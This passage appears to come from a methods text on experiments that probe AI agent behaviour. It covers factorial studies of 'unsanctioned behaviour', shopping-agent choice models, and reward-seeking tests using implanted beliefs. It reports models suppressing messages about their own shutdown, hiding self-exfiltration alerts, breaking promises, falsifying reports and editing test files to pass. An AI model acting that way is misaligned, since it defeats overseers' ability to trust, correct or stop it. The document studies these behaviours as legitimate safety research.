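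CausalFlow's score includes no such comparison, and allowing more tries can only raise it. For programming tasks, the method limits this problem by executing the corrected code, which removes much of the randomness after the correction. In most repaired runs it identified only one or two steps as causes of the failure, so lucky successes were probably less common than in the example. In the web tasks, however, a language model predicts whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of two benchmarks, and 90.9 and 86.2 per cent were correct. They also repeated the procedure three times on 12 failed maths runs, and the repair rate varied with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, but a steady repair rate does not show that the method identifies the same steps each time.

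Shah's method accounts for chance better because it estimates a rate and reports the uncertainty. One success in five gives a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 62 per cent, so five reruns establish little. Redrawing a step without changing anything else is also the right control for a deliberate edit of that step. In long runs, however, the method tests many steps and selects the latest one that passes, so a single false positive near the end can make it select the wrong step.

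In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Researchers making such a claim should restore the agent's situation at that point, change only that part of the history, and actually run the agent from there. They could repair an earlier error, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute harmless text of equal length, or insert an error.

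Relying on finished runs can mislead, as a collection of attacks on agents illustrates. Data returned by online services carried the harmful content in 84.9 per cent of successful attacks, but 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks delivered it that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that services are especially dangerous.

The standard also requires measuring how faithfully the restored situation reproduces the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in a test environment where tools fail at random and restored each five times, using a fixed program in place of the language model. The copies of each situation agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at a tool failure rate of 5 per cent and in 20 cases at a rate of 20 per cent. The saved files had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined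 which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error, as would checking only the final scores, which never differed. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay* and CausalFlow, reports such a measurement. An exact match may be impossible for a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of four repeated calls reproduced the earlier answer. For these models, investigators have to compare success rates over many edited and unedited reruns, and check that unedited reruns from the restored point behave like the original agent.

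## Randomising many features of a situation at once

Editing one feature at a time shows that feature's effect when everything else is held fixed. In the fundraising email case, changing the country mattered little until the researchers had removed most of the other reasons for disclosure. The results of a factorial experiment depend less on the starting point. The researcher switches several features on and off independently, runs the agent in many of the combinations, and estimates each feature's effect across all of those runs.

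### Two features and four cells

Suppose an AI assistant sorts a manager's messages and sometimes hides one. Its instructions may or may not give it a goal, and the messages may or may not reveal that the company has turned against that goal. These are invented rates of hiding a message:

| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 10% | 10% |
| Goal | 10% | 50% |

The two features affect the rate only when both are present, like the lamp and the bell under the "both" rule. Adding one feature to a situation with neither doesn't change the rate, but removing one from a situation with both lowers it by 40 points.

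A researcher who runs all four cells sees that the goal has no effect without the conflict and a 40-point effect with it. The main effect is the average of the two effects, 20 points, and the interaction is the difference between them, 40 points.

Factorial designs also make better use of each run. With three on-off features and 800 runs, a one-at-a-time design needs four versions of the situation, so it compares 200 runs with 200 for each feature. A factorial design spreads the runs over eight combinations, and every run counts towards all three comparisons, each of 400 runs with 400. At rates near 50 per cent, this cuts the standard error of each effect from 5 points to 3.5. Interactions are harder to measure because each is a difference between two differences, each of which uses half the data. The standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of a main effect, and matching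 the precision takes four times as many runs.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The largest experiment of this kind on language-model agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own against norms or human intentions. They avoid the word "misaligned" because it suggests the model's values caused the behaviour, and their observations often allow other explanations.

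The researchers built 11 environments from six basic scenarios. In one, a workplace assistant chooses which messages the chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can file away a security alert about an AI system copying itself out of the company. A language model, GPT-5, judged each run against a written description of the forbidden act. They chose 12 factors to vary. Four environments included all 12, and the other seven lacked one to three.

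| Factor | What changes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | The system prompt gives the model a goal, or doesn't | Strategic |
| Goal conflict | Messages show people turning against that goal, or don't | Strategic |
| Threat | The model faces replacement, a lesser threat or none | Strategic |
| Oversight | A person will check the model's actions, or no check is mentioned | Strategic |
| Efficacy | The forbidden act would work, or would achieve nothing | Strategic |
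| Reasoning privacy | The prompt states who can read the model's reasoning | Strategic |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | From "be creative" to a ban on deception and sabotage | Non-strategic |
| Independence instruction | From acting alone to deferring to people | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning instruction | How the model should think before acting | Non-strategic |
| Filler | Much or little irrelevant material | Non-strategic |
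| Date | One of eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning tag | The name of the tag around the model's reasoning | Non-strategic |

The division comes from the instrumental convergence thesis that agents with very different goals would share certain sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Strategic factors change how much the forbidden act would serve these sub-goals. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the factors was a judgement call.

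An environment with all 12 factors allows more than seven million combinations, since some factors have up to eight settings. The researchers therefore set each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models took the unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of runs, but that figure means little on its own because the researchers sampled some models and environments far more heavily than others.

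### Odds ratios

With most combinations missing from the data, a statistical model has to fill the gaps. For each pair of language model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues assume that

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where p is the probability of the unsanctioned action, b is a baseline, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is what the current setting of factor i adds. This is a logistic regression, one kind of generalised linear model. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds: a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. If switching a factor on adds c to the right-hand side, it multiplies the odds by eᶜ, and this multiplier is the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 10 per cent to 14.3 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

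An odds ratio depends on the starting probability as well as the size of the change. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both four percentage points, but the odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.17.

The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, the range of values each coefficient could plausibly take before the researchers see any data. The prior for each cᵢ is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The data then narrow this range, and the researchers report the average and a 95 per cent interval of the narrowed range. If a model almost never misbehaves, its data barely narrow the range. The researchers left six of the 23 models out of the model-by-model comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors because they had so little evidence about them.

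The equation contains no interactions. If it were fitted to equal numbers of runs from the four cells of the invented example, it would predict rates of about 4, 16, 16 and 44 per cent instead of 10, 10, 10 and 50. It would give each feature an odds ratio of about 4.2, although neither has an effect alone. Randomising the factors makes interactions measurable, but the analyst still has to include them in the equation. Järviniemi and colleagues tried a few interactions involving efficacy and found nothing significant. They did not pursue others, which they expected to be small, imprecise and likely to average out across models and environments.

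### The guard against circular analysis

In the first versions of these environments, the models typically never misbehaved. The researchers modified the environments until some models did, sometimes trying around a dozen changes. This risks circular analysis, using the same effect both to choose an environment and to draw conclusions from it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs whatever the wording, so a threat of replacement makes no difference. Researchers try 20 wordings that all include the threat, with ten runs each. There is a 77 per cent chance that, by luck, the model misbehaves in three or more runs for at least one wording. If they keep that wording, delete the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 10 per cent, and they may conclude that the threat had tripled it.

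Rerunning the chosen wording with the threat still in place would show how much of its success was due to luck. It would not remove a second bias, which is that the search favours wordings that work only in combination with the threat.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each modification on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, and looked for changes that raised the average rate. Some bias may remain because they had made the conditions they expected to cause trouble more common. Where these factors varied, 75 per cent of runs contained a goal conflict and 89 per cent a goal instruction. Modifications that worked well with a conflict therefore had more influence on the design, which could inflate the measured effect of conflict, though the researchers consider this a minor problem. Testing on random combinations also doesn't make the environments typical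 of ordinary use, since the researchers still selected them for provoking misbehaviour.

### What changed the models' behaviour

Goal instructions, goal conflict, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions had the largest effects. UK AISI estimates odds ratios of roughly 1.5 for each of the first two, though these vary with model capability. Under the equation, the two together would multiply the odds by 2.25, raising a rate of 10 per cent to 20 per cent.

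The researchers also fitted the equation separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. The direction of the effect was less consistent for threats and reasoning privacy, and less consistent still for oversight and efficacy. Extra filler made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and it had almost no effect on Google's.

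The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability. The importance of strategic factors as a whole showed no clear trend across the groups. Goal conflict seemed to matter more for the more capable groups, but much of that evidence comes from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to email a colleague and object to a purchase of computer chips before the deal goes through. The three Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because time was short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply in 1,326 of 2,498 runs. Three quarters of the runs had a goal conflict, so if nearly all the failures occurred in those runs, the failure rate there was about 70 per cent.

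Asking before sending a contentious email may be good judgement. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three others where the unsanctioned act was debatable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the two most capable groups. The evidence that these effects vary with capability is therefore weak. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked that they might be in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion of this in 30 per cent of the transcripts checked, so its behaviour in these environments may not carry over to real work.

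### Why the two groups came out even

The researchers measured how much each group of factors improved the equation's predictions. Let A be the improvement in fit (in log-likelihood) from the six strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the six non-strategic factors alone, and C the improvement from all 12. Then

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

The share is the Shapley value for two groups, divided by the total. It was slightly over half overall, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data.

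A different list of factors would have given a different share. Suppose A and B are both 50 and C is 100, so the strategic share is 50 per cent. If the researchers had left out the two influential instructions and B had dropped to 10, C would be about 60. The strategic share would then be (50 − 10 + 60)/120 = 83 per cent, even though the language models were the same. UK AISI therefore describes the exact difference between the groups as "somewhat arbitrary".

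The improvement in fit from including a factor also depends on how often each setting occurs. For a small effect of an on-off factor, the improvement is roughly proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of runs with the factor on. Goal instructions were on in 89 per cent of runs, so a small effect from them would improve the fit only about 40 per cent as much as it would if they were on in half the runs.

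The share also covers only the variation that the 12 factors explain. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated some combinations 29 more times to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. In the few model-environment pairs they checked, an equation with extra factors specific to each environment captured, on average, roughly half of the predictable variation, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. The share therefore does not mean that half of all unsanctioned behaviour is strategic.

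### Pursuing a goal or noticing an opportunity

An odds ratio above 1 for goal conflict could have two quite different explanations. The workplace assistant may be suppressing a message because that helps it pursue the goal in its instructions. Or several paragraphs about a dispute may simply make the message, and the possibility of suppressing it, more prominent.

The efficacy factor comes closest to showing whether the models respond to consequences or to salient parts of the story. An assistant that suppresses a message for the sake of the result should do so less often when suppression would achieve nothing. Efficacy had little effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that salience mattered more than consequences. However, their efficacy edits were often subtle, such as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later anyway, whereas the conflicts ran to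 multiple paragraphs. A model that overlooked the calendar entry would behave the same way with or without it, whatever the model's aims.

A sharper prediction is that efficacy should matter more when the assistant has a goal. The researchers tested for this interaction, among others, and found none. But only 11 per cent of runs lacked a goal instruction and 15 per cent made the act futile, so fewer than 2 per cent combined the two.

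In its summary, UK AISI takes the results as support for the view that earlier incidents were partly "genuine misalignment". The paper concludes more cautiously that the work provides no direct evidence on such deeper questions. This reading fits the data better because the experiment did not distinguish between the two accounts.

### What AI shopping agents respond to

Shopping suits a randomised experiment because every run ends in a choice, and the features on a product page are easy to vary. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. An agent receives a screenshot and a request to buy something, such as a good stapler for a typical person.

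For each run, the researchers shuffled the positions and randomly changed every price, rating and number of reviews. They also assigned labels at random: "Sponsored" to between one and four products, "Overall Pick" to one, and a notice of low stock to another. Each of three models made nearly 4,000 choices. The analysis gives product j a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, labels and other features plus a constant for the product itself, and assumes that

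P(agent buys j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

This conditional logit model extends logistic regression to a choice among several options. The researchers also use it to express each feature's effect as a price change. If a feature adds β to the score and the logarithm of price has the coefficient β_price, a seller who gains the feature can multiply the price by exp(−β/β_price) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 and the price coefficient is −1.623, so the multiplier is exp(0.653) = 1.92, a rise of 92 per cent.

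| Change to a product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures depend on the assumed form of the equation. The random changes more than doubled a product's price only about 1 per cent of the time, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about price rises that large.

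The agents relied on position even though the researchers had assigned it at random, so it carried no information about quality in this shop. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it reduced the top-row effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not eliminate it. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain text list, so the page's visual layout cannot fully explain it. But adding an instruction to prioritise price made all three models far more sensitive to price and almost eliminated the advantage of the "Overall Pick" label.

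The measured effects are specific to the model version tested. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly disfavoured the top row (odds ratio 0.93), while its replacement favoured it (odds ratio 1.80). In a later poster featuring Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the same researchers again report that position effects differ between models and that "Sponsored" labels reduce sales.

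The 2025 experiment excluded step-by-step reasoning, which may have increased the effect of position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning-effort settings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents still chose the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when the options were otherwise similar. This is enough to distort a careless experiment. If the cheaper product always came first, a preference for the first position would look like a preference for low prices.

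### Comparing the two experiments

Both experiments randomise the features, so they measure each feature's average effect across the tested mixture of situations. The shopping results are easier to interpret because the edits change less besides the intended feature. Changing a price changes one number, whereas adding a goal conflict adds paragraphs of text that may also change the tone of the scene and what the model attends to. Adding a goal conflict therefore risks being a fat-hand intervention, meaning one that changes more than the intended feature. The shopping researchers also avoided the main source of circularity, because they did not have to search for environments in which agents would buy something.

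Including a price also lets researchers compare the effects of the shopping features in a common unit, money. In *Propensity Inference*, the size of a factor's effect depends on how forcefully the researchers worded that factor, and there is no obvious way to make a threat of replacement as strong as an instruction to consult people.

Neither experiment establishes how an agent combines its cues. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that shopping agents responded less to price when the products' ratings also differed, and suggests that they follow a hierarchy in which ratings come first. A weaker effect in percentage points is not enough to show a hierarchy, because the effect can shrink even when the agent weighs price in the same way. Suppose a lower price always multiplies the odds of choosing a product by 9. It then raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent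 when the ratings are equal, but only from 1 to 8 per cent when a rival has a much better rating.

Deciding which effects are mistakes requires information from outside both experiments. In the mock shop, the researchers assigned the "Overall Pick" label at random, so it was as uninformative as position, but on a real site it may reflect sales or returns. An agent that trusts the label could be applying a sensible rule in a shop where the label is meaningless. Similarly, an assistant that asks for confirmation during a dispute may be doing what its user would want, even though the delay counts as unsanctioned in the experiment.

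## Changing what the agent is told or believes is rewarded

The edits described so far changed things an agent could observe, such as a price, a threat or the position of a coin. Reward is different because a trained policy usually does not observe it. In CoinRun, the 10 points for the coin shaped the network during training but do not appear on the screen. If an engineer sets the coin's value to zero after training, the agent will make the same moves as before. This is true whether the agent seeks coins or just runs to the right, so the engineer cannot use this edit to find out which it does.

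A change in reward affects behaviour only if it reaches the policy. The agent may see the reward, or someone may tell it what earns reward. A language model may also have beliefs about what developers reward, because it has read a lot about how they train such models. If none of these applies, the engineer can retrain the agent under the new reward, but this produces a different policy.

### Spoiling the food a rat works for

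Psychologists faced a similar question about animals much earlier. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects that food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. To separate these explanations, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food by making the rats ill after they ate it, and gave a control group an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever, which no longer delivered food.

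The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. They must have combined what they had learned earlier, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The control group rules out a general effect of illness, and a further test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

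This procedure is called outcome devaluation. An action that stops when its outcome loses its value is goal-directed, and one that continues is habitual. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats with moderate training tend to stop pressing, while rats with extensive training tend to carry on. The review also describes the distinction formally. A "model-free" learner stores a single value for pressing, say 1, and keeps it until further presses change it. A "model-based" learner stores that pressing leads to food and that food is worth 1, so when the food's value drops to 0, it values pressing at 0 without pressing again.

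*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two ways to run this test on a trained agent. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The first method works only if the agent can still learn from that phase or remember it, and the second requires an agent that understands and believes the statement. Adams and Dickinson's rats ate less of the food that had made them ill, which showed that they had learned to devalue it. Without a similar check that a machine has registered the change, an action that continues is poor evidence of habit.

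### Stating the goal or the grader's taste in the prompt

The easiest edit for a language-model agent is to tell it what counts as success. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid worlds into text. Some of these worlds have two scores, an "observed" reward with a flaw and a "hidden" score for what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the designer wants laps of a track, but an agent can also collect observed reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The prompt normally describes the grid and available moves but doesn't mention a goal.

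When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of about 45. They describe its earlier behaviour as a clear exploit, but its observed reward had been −19.94 out of about 50, so it had not been collecting the flawed reward either. The instruction also raised the observed reward, to 6.82, and seems to have helped mostly by telling the model what the task was. A sister model that reasons at length scored 48.42 without being given a goal, so the instruction was not the only way to find the right behaviour.

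A language model may also have beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its output in training or testing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. By this definition, the agent that steps on and off an arrow tile is not reward-seeking if it has no notion of a grader. A model that does what users want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Reading the chain of thought is not enough to tell them apart, because studies of internal activations suggest that a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

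An easy test is to put the conflict in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues added a note to short programming questions saying, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second version swapped the two preferences. The choice of style doesn't affect whether the code works. As a basic check of the test, the researchers explicitly ordered a model to please one party, and its code followed that party's preference.

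They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different stages of its training. An early and a late checkpoint both favoured the grader, but how strongly depended on incidental details. When the note was in the user's message, the late checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 69 points and the early one by 56. When the note was in either of the two other places where a developer can put instructions, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more strongly. For GPT-5.5, adding one seemingly irrelevant line at the top of the prompt changed the grader's leads of 19 and 40 points to deficits of 9 and 5.

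Højmark and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding such notes. A model may not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop, and a capable model may think the stated conflict is a test and try to give the answer the tester wants. They also criticize the method because it failed to show reward-seeking growing during training. That argument is weaker because it assumes the growth that the method was supposed to measure, and they concede that the flat results fit either view. The swings caused by trivial changes to the prompt are a better reason to distrust the method.

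### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their alternative is to change what the model believes before the test. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented texts that all take some claim for granted. They first describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) higher marks than ordinary loops. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and training manuals. The researchers then train the model under study on these documents. The test prompt can now be an ordinary programming question that doesn't mention anyone's preferences.

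The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model responding to it. If they did, the model could simply imitate the behaviour it had read about.

Implanting only one belief gave misleading results. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that requires list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Models like this one changed their code by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not show whom they had been trained to please. Belief transfer is not necessarily a mistake, since a grader's taste is reasonable evidence of what users want if nothing else is known.

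They therefore implant two opposed beliefs at once and train a second copy of the model on the reversed pair. The table shows how some idealised models would write their code.

| Model | Knows only that the grader likes comprehensions | Copy 1: grader likes comprehensions, users like loops | Copy 2: grader likes loops, users like comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | comprehensions | comprehensions | loops |
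| Follows users | comprehensions, if it assumes users agree | loops | comprehensions |
| Follows neither | usual style | usual style | usual style |

If R₁ is the share of answers with comprehensions from copy 1 and R₂ the share from copy 2, the measure is

gap = ln[ R₁ / (1 − R₁) ] − ln[ R₂ / (1 − R₂) ]

This gap is a difference in log-odds, the scale of the logistic regression in *Propensity Inference*. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues prefer log-odds to percentage points because a habit already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. To avoid infinite values, they estimate each rate with the counting rule used by Déletang and colleagues, which never gives exactly 0 or 1.

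The gap shows only which party has more influence. Suppose the grader's wish shifts the log-odds by *g* toward the style it favours, and the users' opposite wish shifts them by *u* toward the other style. The gap is then 2(*g* − *u*). A model with *g* = 3 and *u* = 2 gets the same score as one with *g* = 1 and *u* = 0, although the grader's wish has far more influence on the first. The gap between the grader and the fictional European law is the closest thing to an absolute measure of the grader's influence, because the law has no natural place in a programming task and so probably has little influence of its own.

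### A check on models with a known target

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, then applied the belief updates to each. On short Python tasks, every organism favored the coding style its own target was said to prefer. The organism trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the update said the grader liked comprehensions and users liked loops than when it said the reverse.

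On three other sets of programming tasks, the organism trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the organism itself, because their other checks showed that it had learned its role least well and the original model already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, and training did move the model towards users from where it started. But the check failed on the comparison between grader and user, which matters most in practice. A change in the gap after training is therefore better evidence than the sign of a single gap.

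### The promise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues used the method on four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding-style choices, six pairings of grader, users, leadership and law, and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings that included the grader, with a probability that rounds to 1.000. The gaps in the other three pairings changed much less. In programming tasks built around an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

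One task tests honesty. The agent needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but it gets access only if it promises a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs.

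| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The last column comes from the formula above:

- late: ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2
- early: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.7

The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. With 300 runs per copy, chance variation between runs is far too small to explain the difference between the checkpoints. The same fine-tuned copies showed a similar pattern in a second task, where the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator.

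Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint had before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty made honesty more prominent, whoever was supposed to reward it. Both copies were trained on such documents, so any such effect largely cancels out when they are compared. But the drop makes 40 per cent a poor estimate of how often the early checkpoint would break a promise if its only change were to believe that its grader rewards completion. For the late checkpoint, the copy at 87 per cent stayed close to the original rate, and nearly all of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty.

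### What else the documents may have changed

A later checkpoint might follow the grader more just because it recalls the documents more readily. When the researchers questioned the checkpoints directly, all recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. During the tasks, however, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often, even in reasoning of equal length. To control for this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model had correctly recalled at least one party's preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each grader pairing. This control is weak because in ten of the 14 sets of tasks it kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs.

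In four of the sets of tasks, the models' reasoning also often mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never those of users, the leadership or the law. Some of the gap may therefore come from models that remembered only the grader's side of the conflict. That still counts as reward-seeking under the definition, since the behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, but it is less alarming than a model that considers both sides and chooses the grader's. The late checkpoint did consider both sides in at least one run of the promise task. It recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise. The researchers say they picked this example by hand.

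Contrastive belief updates change a model's weights, so they don't test the effect of inputs alone. They compare two newly fine-tuned copies to draw a conclusion about the original model. Side effects shared by both copies should mostly cancel, but a side effect of only one set of documents would not. For example, the model might find one party's supposed wishes harder to believe. The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, but they did not compare the fine-tuned models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Most results also come from one fine-tuning run each. When the researchers repeated one such run five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by no more than six points, though the five runs shared most of their documents.

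The tests mostly use short programming tasks and follow one training run of one model family. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 would behave. A small gap on a new model would also be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before the implanted beliefs reliably affected behaviour.

The method does not distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A terminal reward-seeker values the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Both will break the promise if they believe the grader rewards doing so. Their behavior should differ when approval no longer serves the other aim, so documents about a grader whose scores have no consequences might separate them.

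### Models that learned to cheat their tests

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The models earned reward for passing the unit tests by any means, and both learned to edit the test files. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. A model that reward hacks is not necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may have learned only a narrow trick.

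The researchers measured how much more often each model used list comprehensions when the grader liked them than when the grader's opponent liked them. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The implanted documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why each model's choice of list syntax came to depend more on the grader's preference. Redwood's staff had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

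These results don't isolate cheating as the cause, because they compare a model with extra reinforcement learning to the same model without it. Training on tests that cannot be cheated might also have made the model more attentive to its grader. Training a third model for equally long on such tests would show how much of the rise comes from cheating.

### Training again under a different reward

Retraining, unlike a belief update, shows which behaviour a reward produces, whether or not the resulting policy has any notion of reward. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained the same kind of network on one task under several rewards. The agent must identify a hidden target. It can call tools that give noisy evidence, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The agent sees the tools' readings but never its reward.

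An invented case shows why the choice of reward matters. Suppose the target is A with probability 0.75 and otherwise B. A tool names the right one 75 per cent of the time, and each call multiplies the final reward by 0.98. Answering "A" at once earns 0.75 on average. A single call cannot improve on that, because even a reading of "B" only brings the odds to evens. Calling once and then answering earns 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. An agent that looks one step ahead will therefore answer immediately. An agent that plans further will call once, answer "A" if the reading agrees, and call again if it does not:

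0.625 × 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.375 × 0.75 × 0.98² ≈ 0.82

Wu and colleagues compared outcome reward, which the agent gets only for its final answer, with process reward, which it gets for the immediate progress made at each step. They defined four candidate policies, including the full planner and the one-step planner, and searched for situations where the candidates act differently. They fixed these situations as the test set before looking at the trained networks, then measured the total variation distance between each network's action probabilities and each candidate's. Networks trained on outcome reward were closest to the full planner, and those trained on one-step process reward were closest to the one-step planner.

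Rewarding each step does not have to shorten an agent's horizon. Wu and colleagues prove that a process reward avoids this exactly when, in every situation, each action that is best under the process reward is also best for the final outcome. One way to guarantee this is to give every situation a score φ and, at each step, add φ(next) − φ(now) to the agent's outcome reward. Over a whole run these additions sum to φ(end) − φ(start), because the terms in between cancel. If φ is zero at the end of every run, the agent's actions cannot change this sum. Networks trained on this type of reward again behaved most like the full planner.

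The researchers also varied how much credit an action gets for progress made later, from none (0) to full credit (1). As they raised this setting from 0.50 to 0.70, the networks switched from resembling the one-step planner to resembling the full planner, and so did the best actions under the training reward. This match is stronger evidence that the reward caused the change than a comparison of two rewards alone. The contrast between outcome and one-step rewards also appeared when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on tasks described in words, and it persisted when they reworded the descriptions.

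"Closest to the full planner" means only that the full planner fit best of the four policies on the list. As with the red and green pills, a policy outside the list might fit better, and Wu and colleagues say that their test does not identify a unique algorithm inside the network.

More training on a flawed reward can also make an agent's behavior worse. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed rewards of their grid worlds. The observed scores rose, but the hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can already earn reward in one way settles on it before trying the safer alternatives.

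### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the reward themselves. When nobody can write down what they want, engineers often train a reward model on human judgements instead. People see two runs of an agent and say which is better, and a network learns to give the better run a higher score. The usual assumption is

P(B preferred to A) = σ( r(B) − r(A) )

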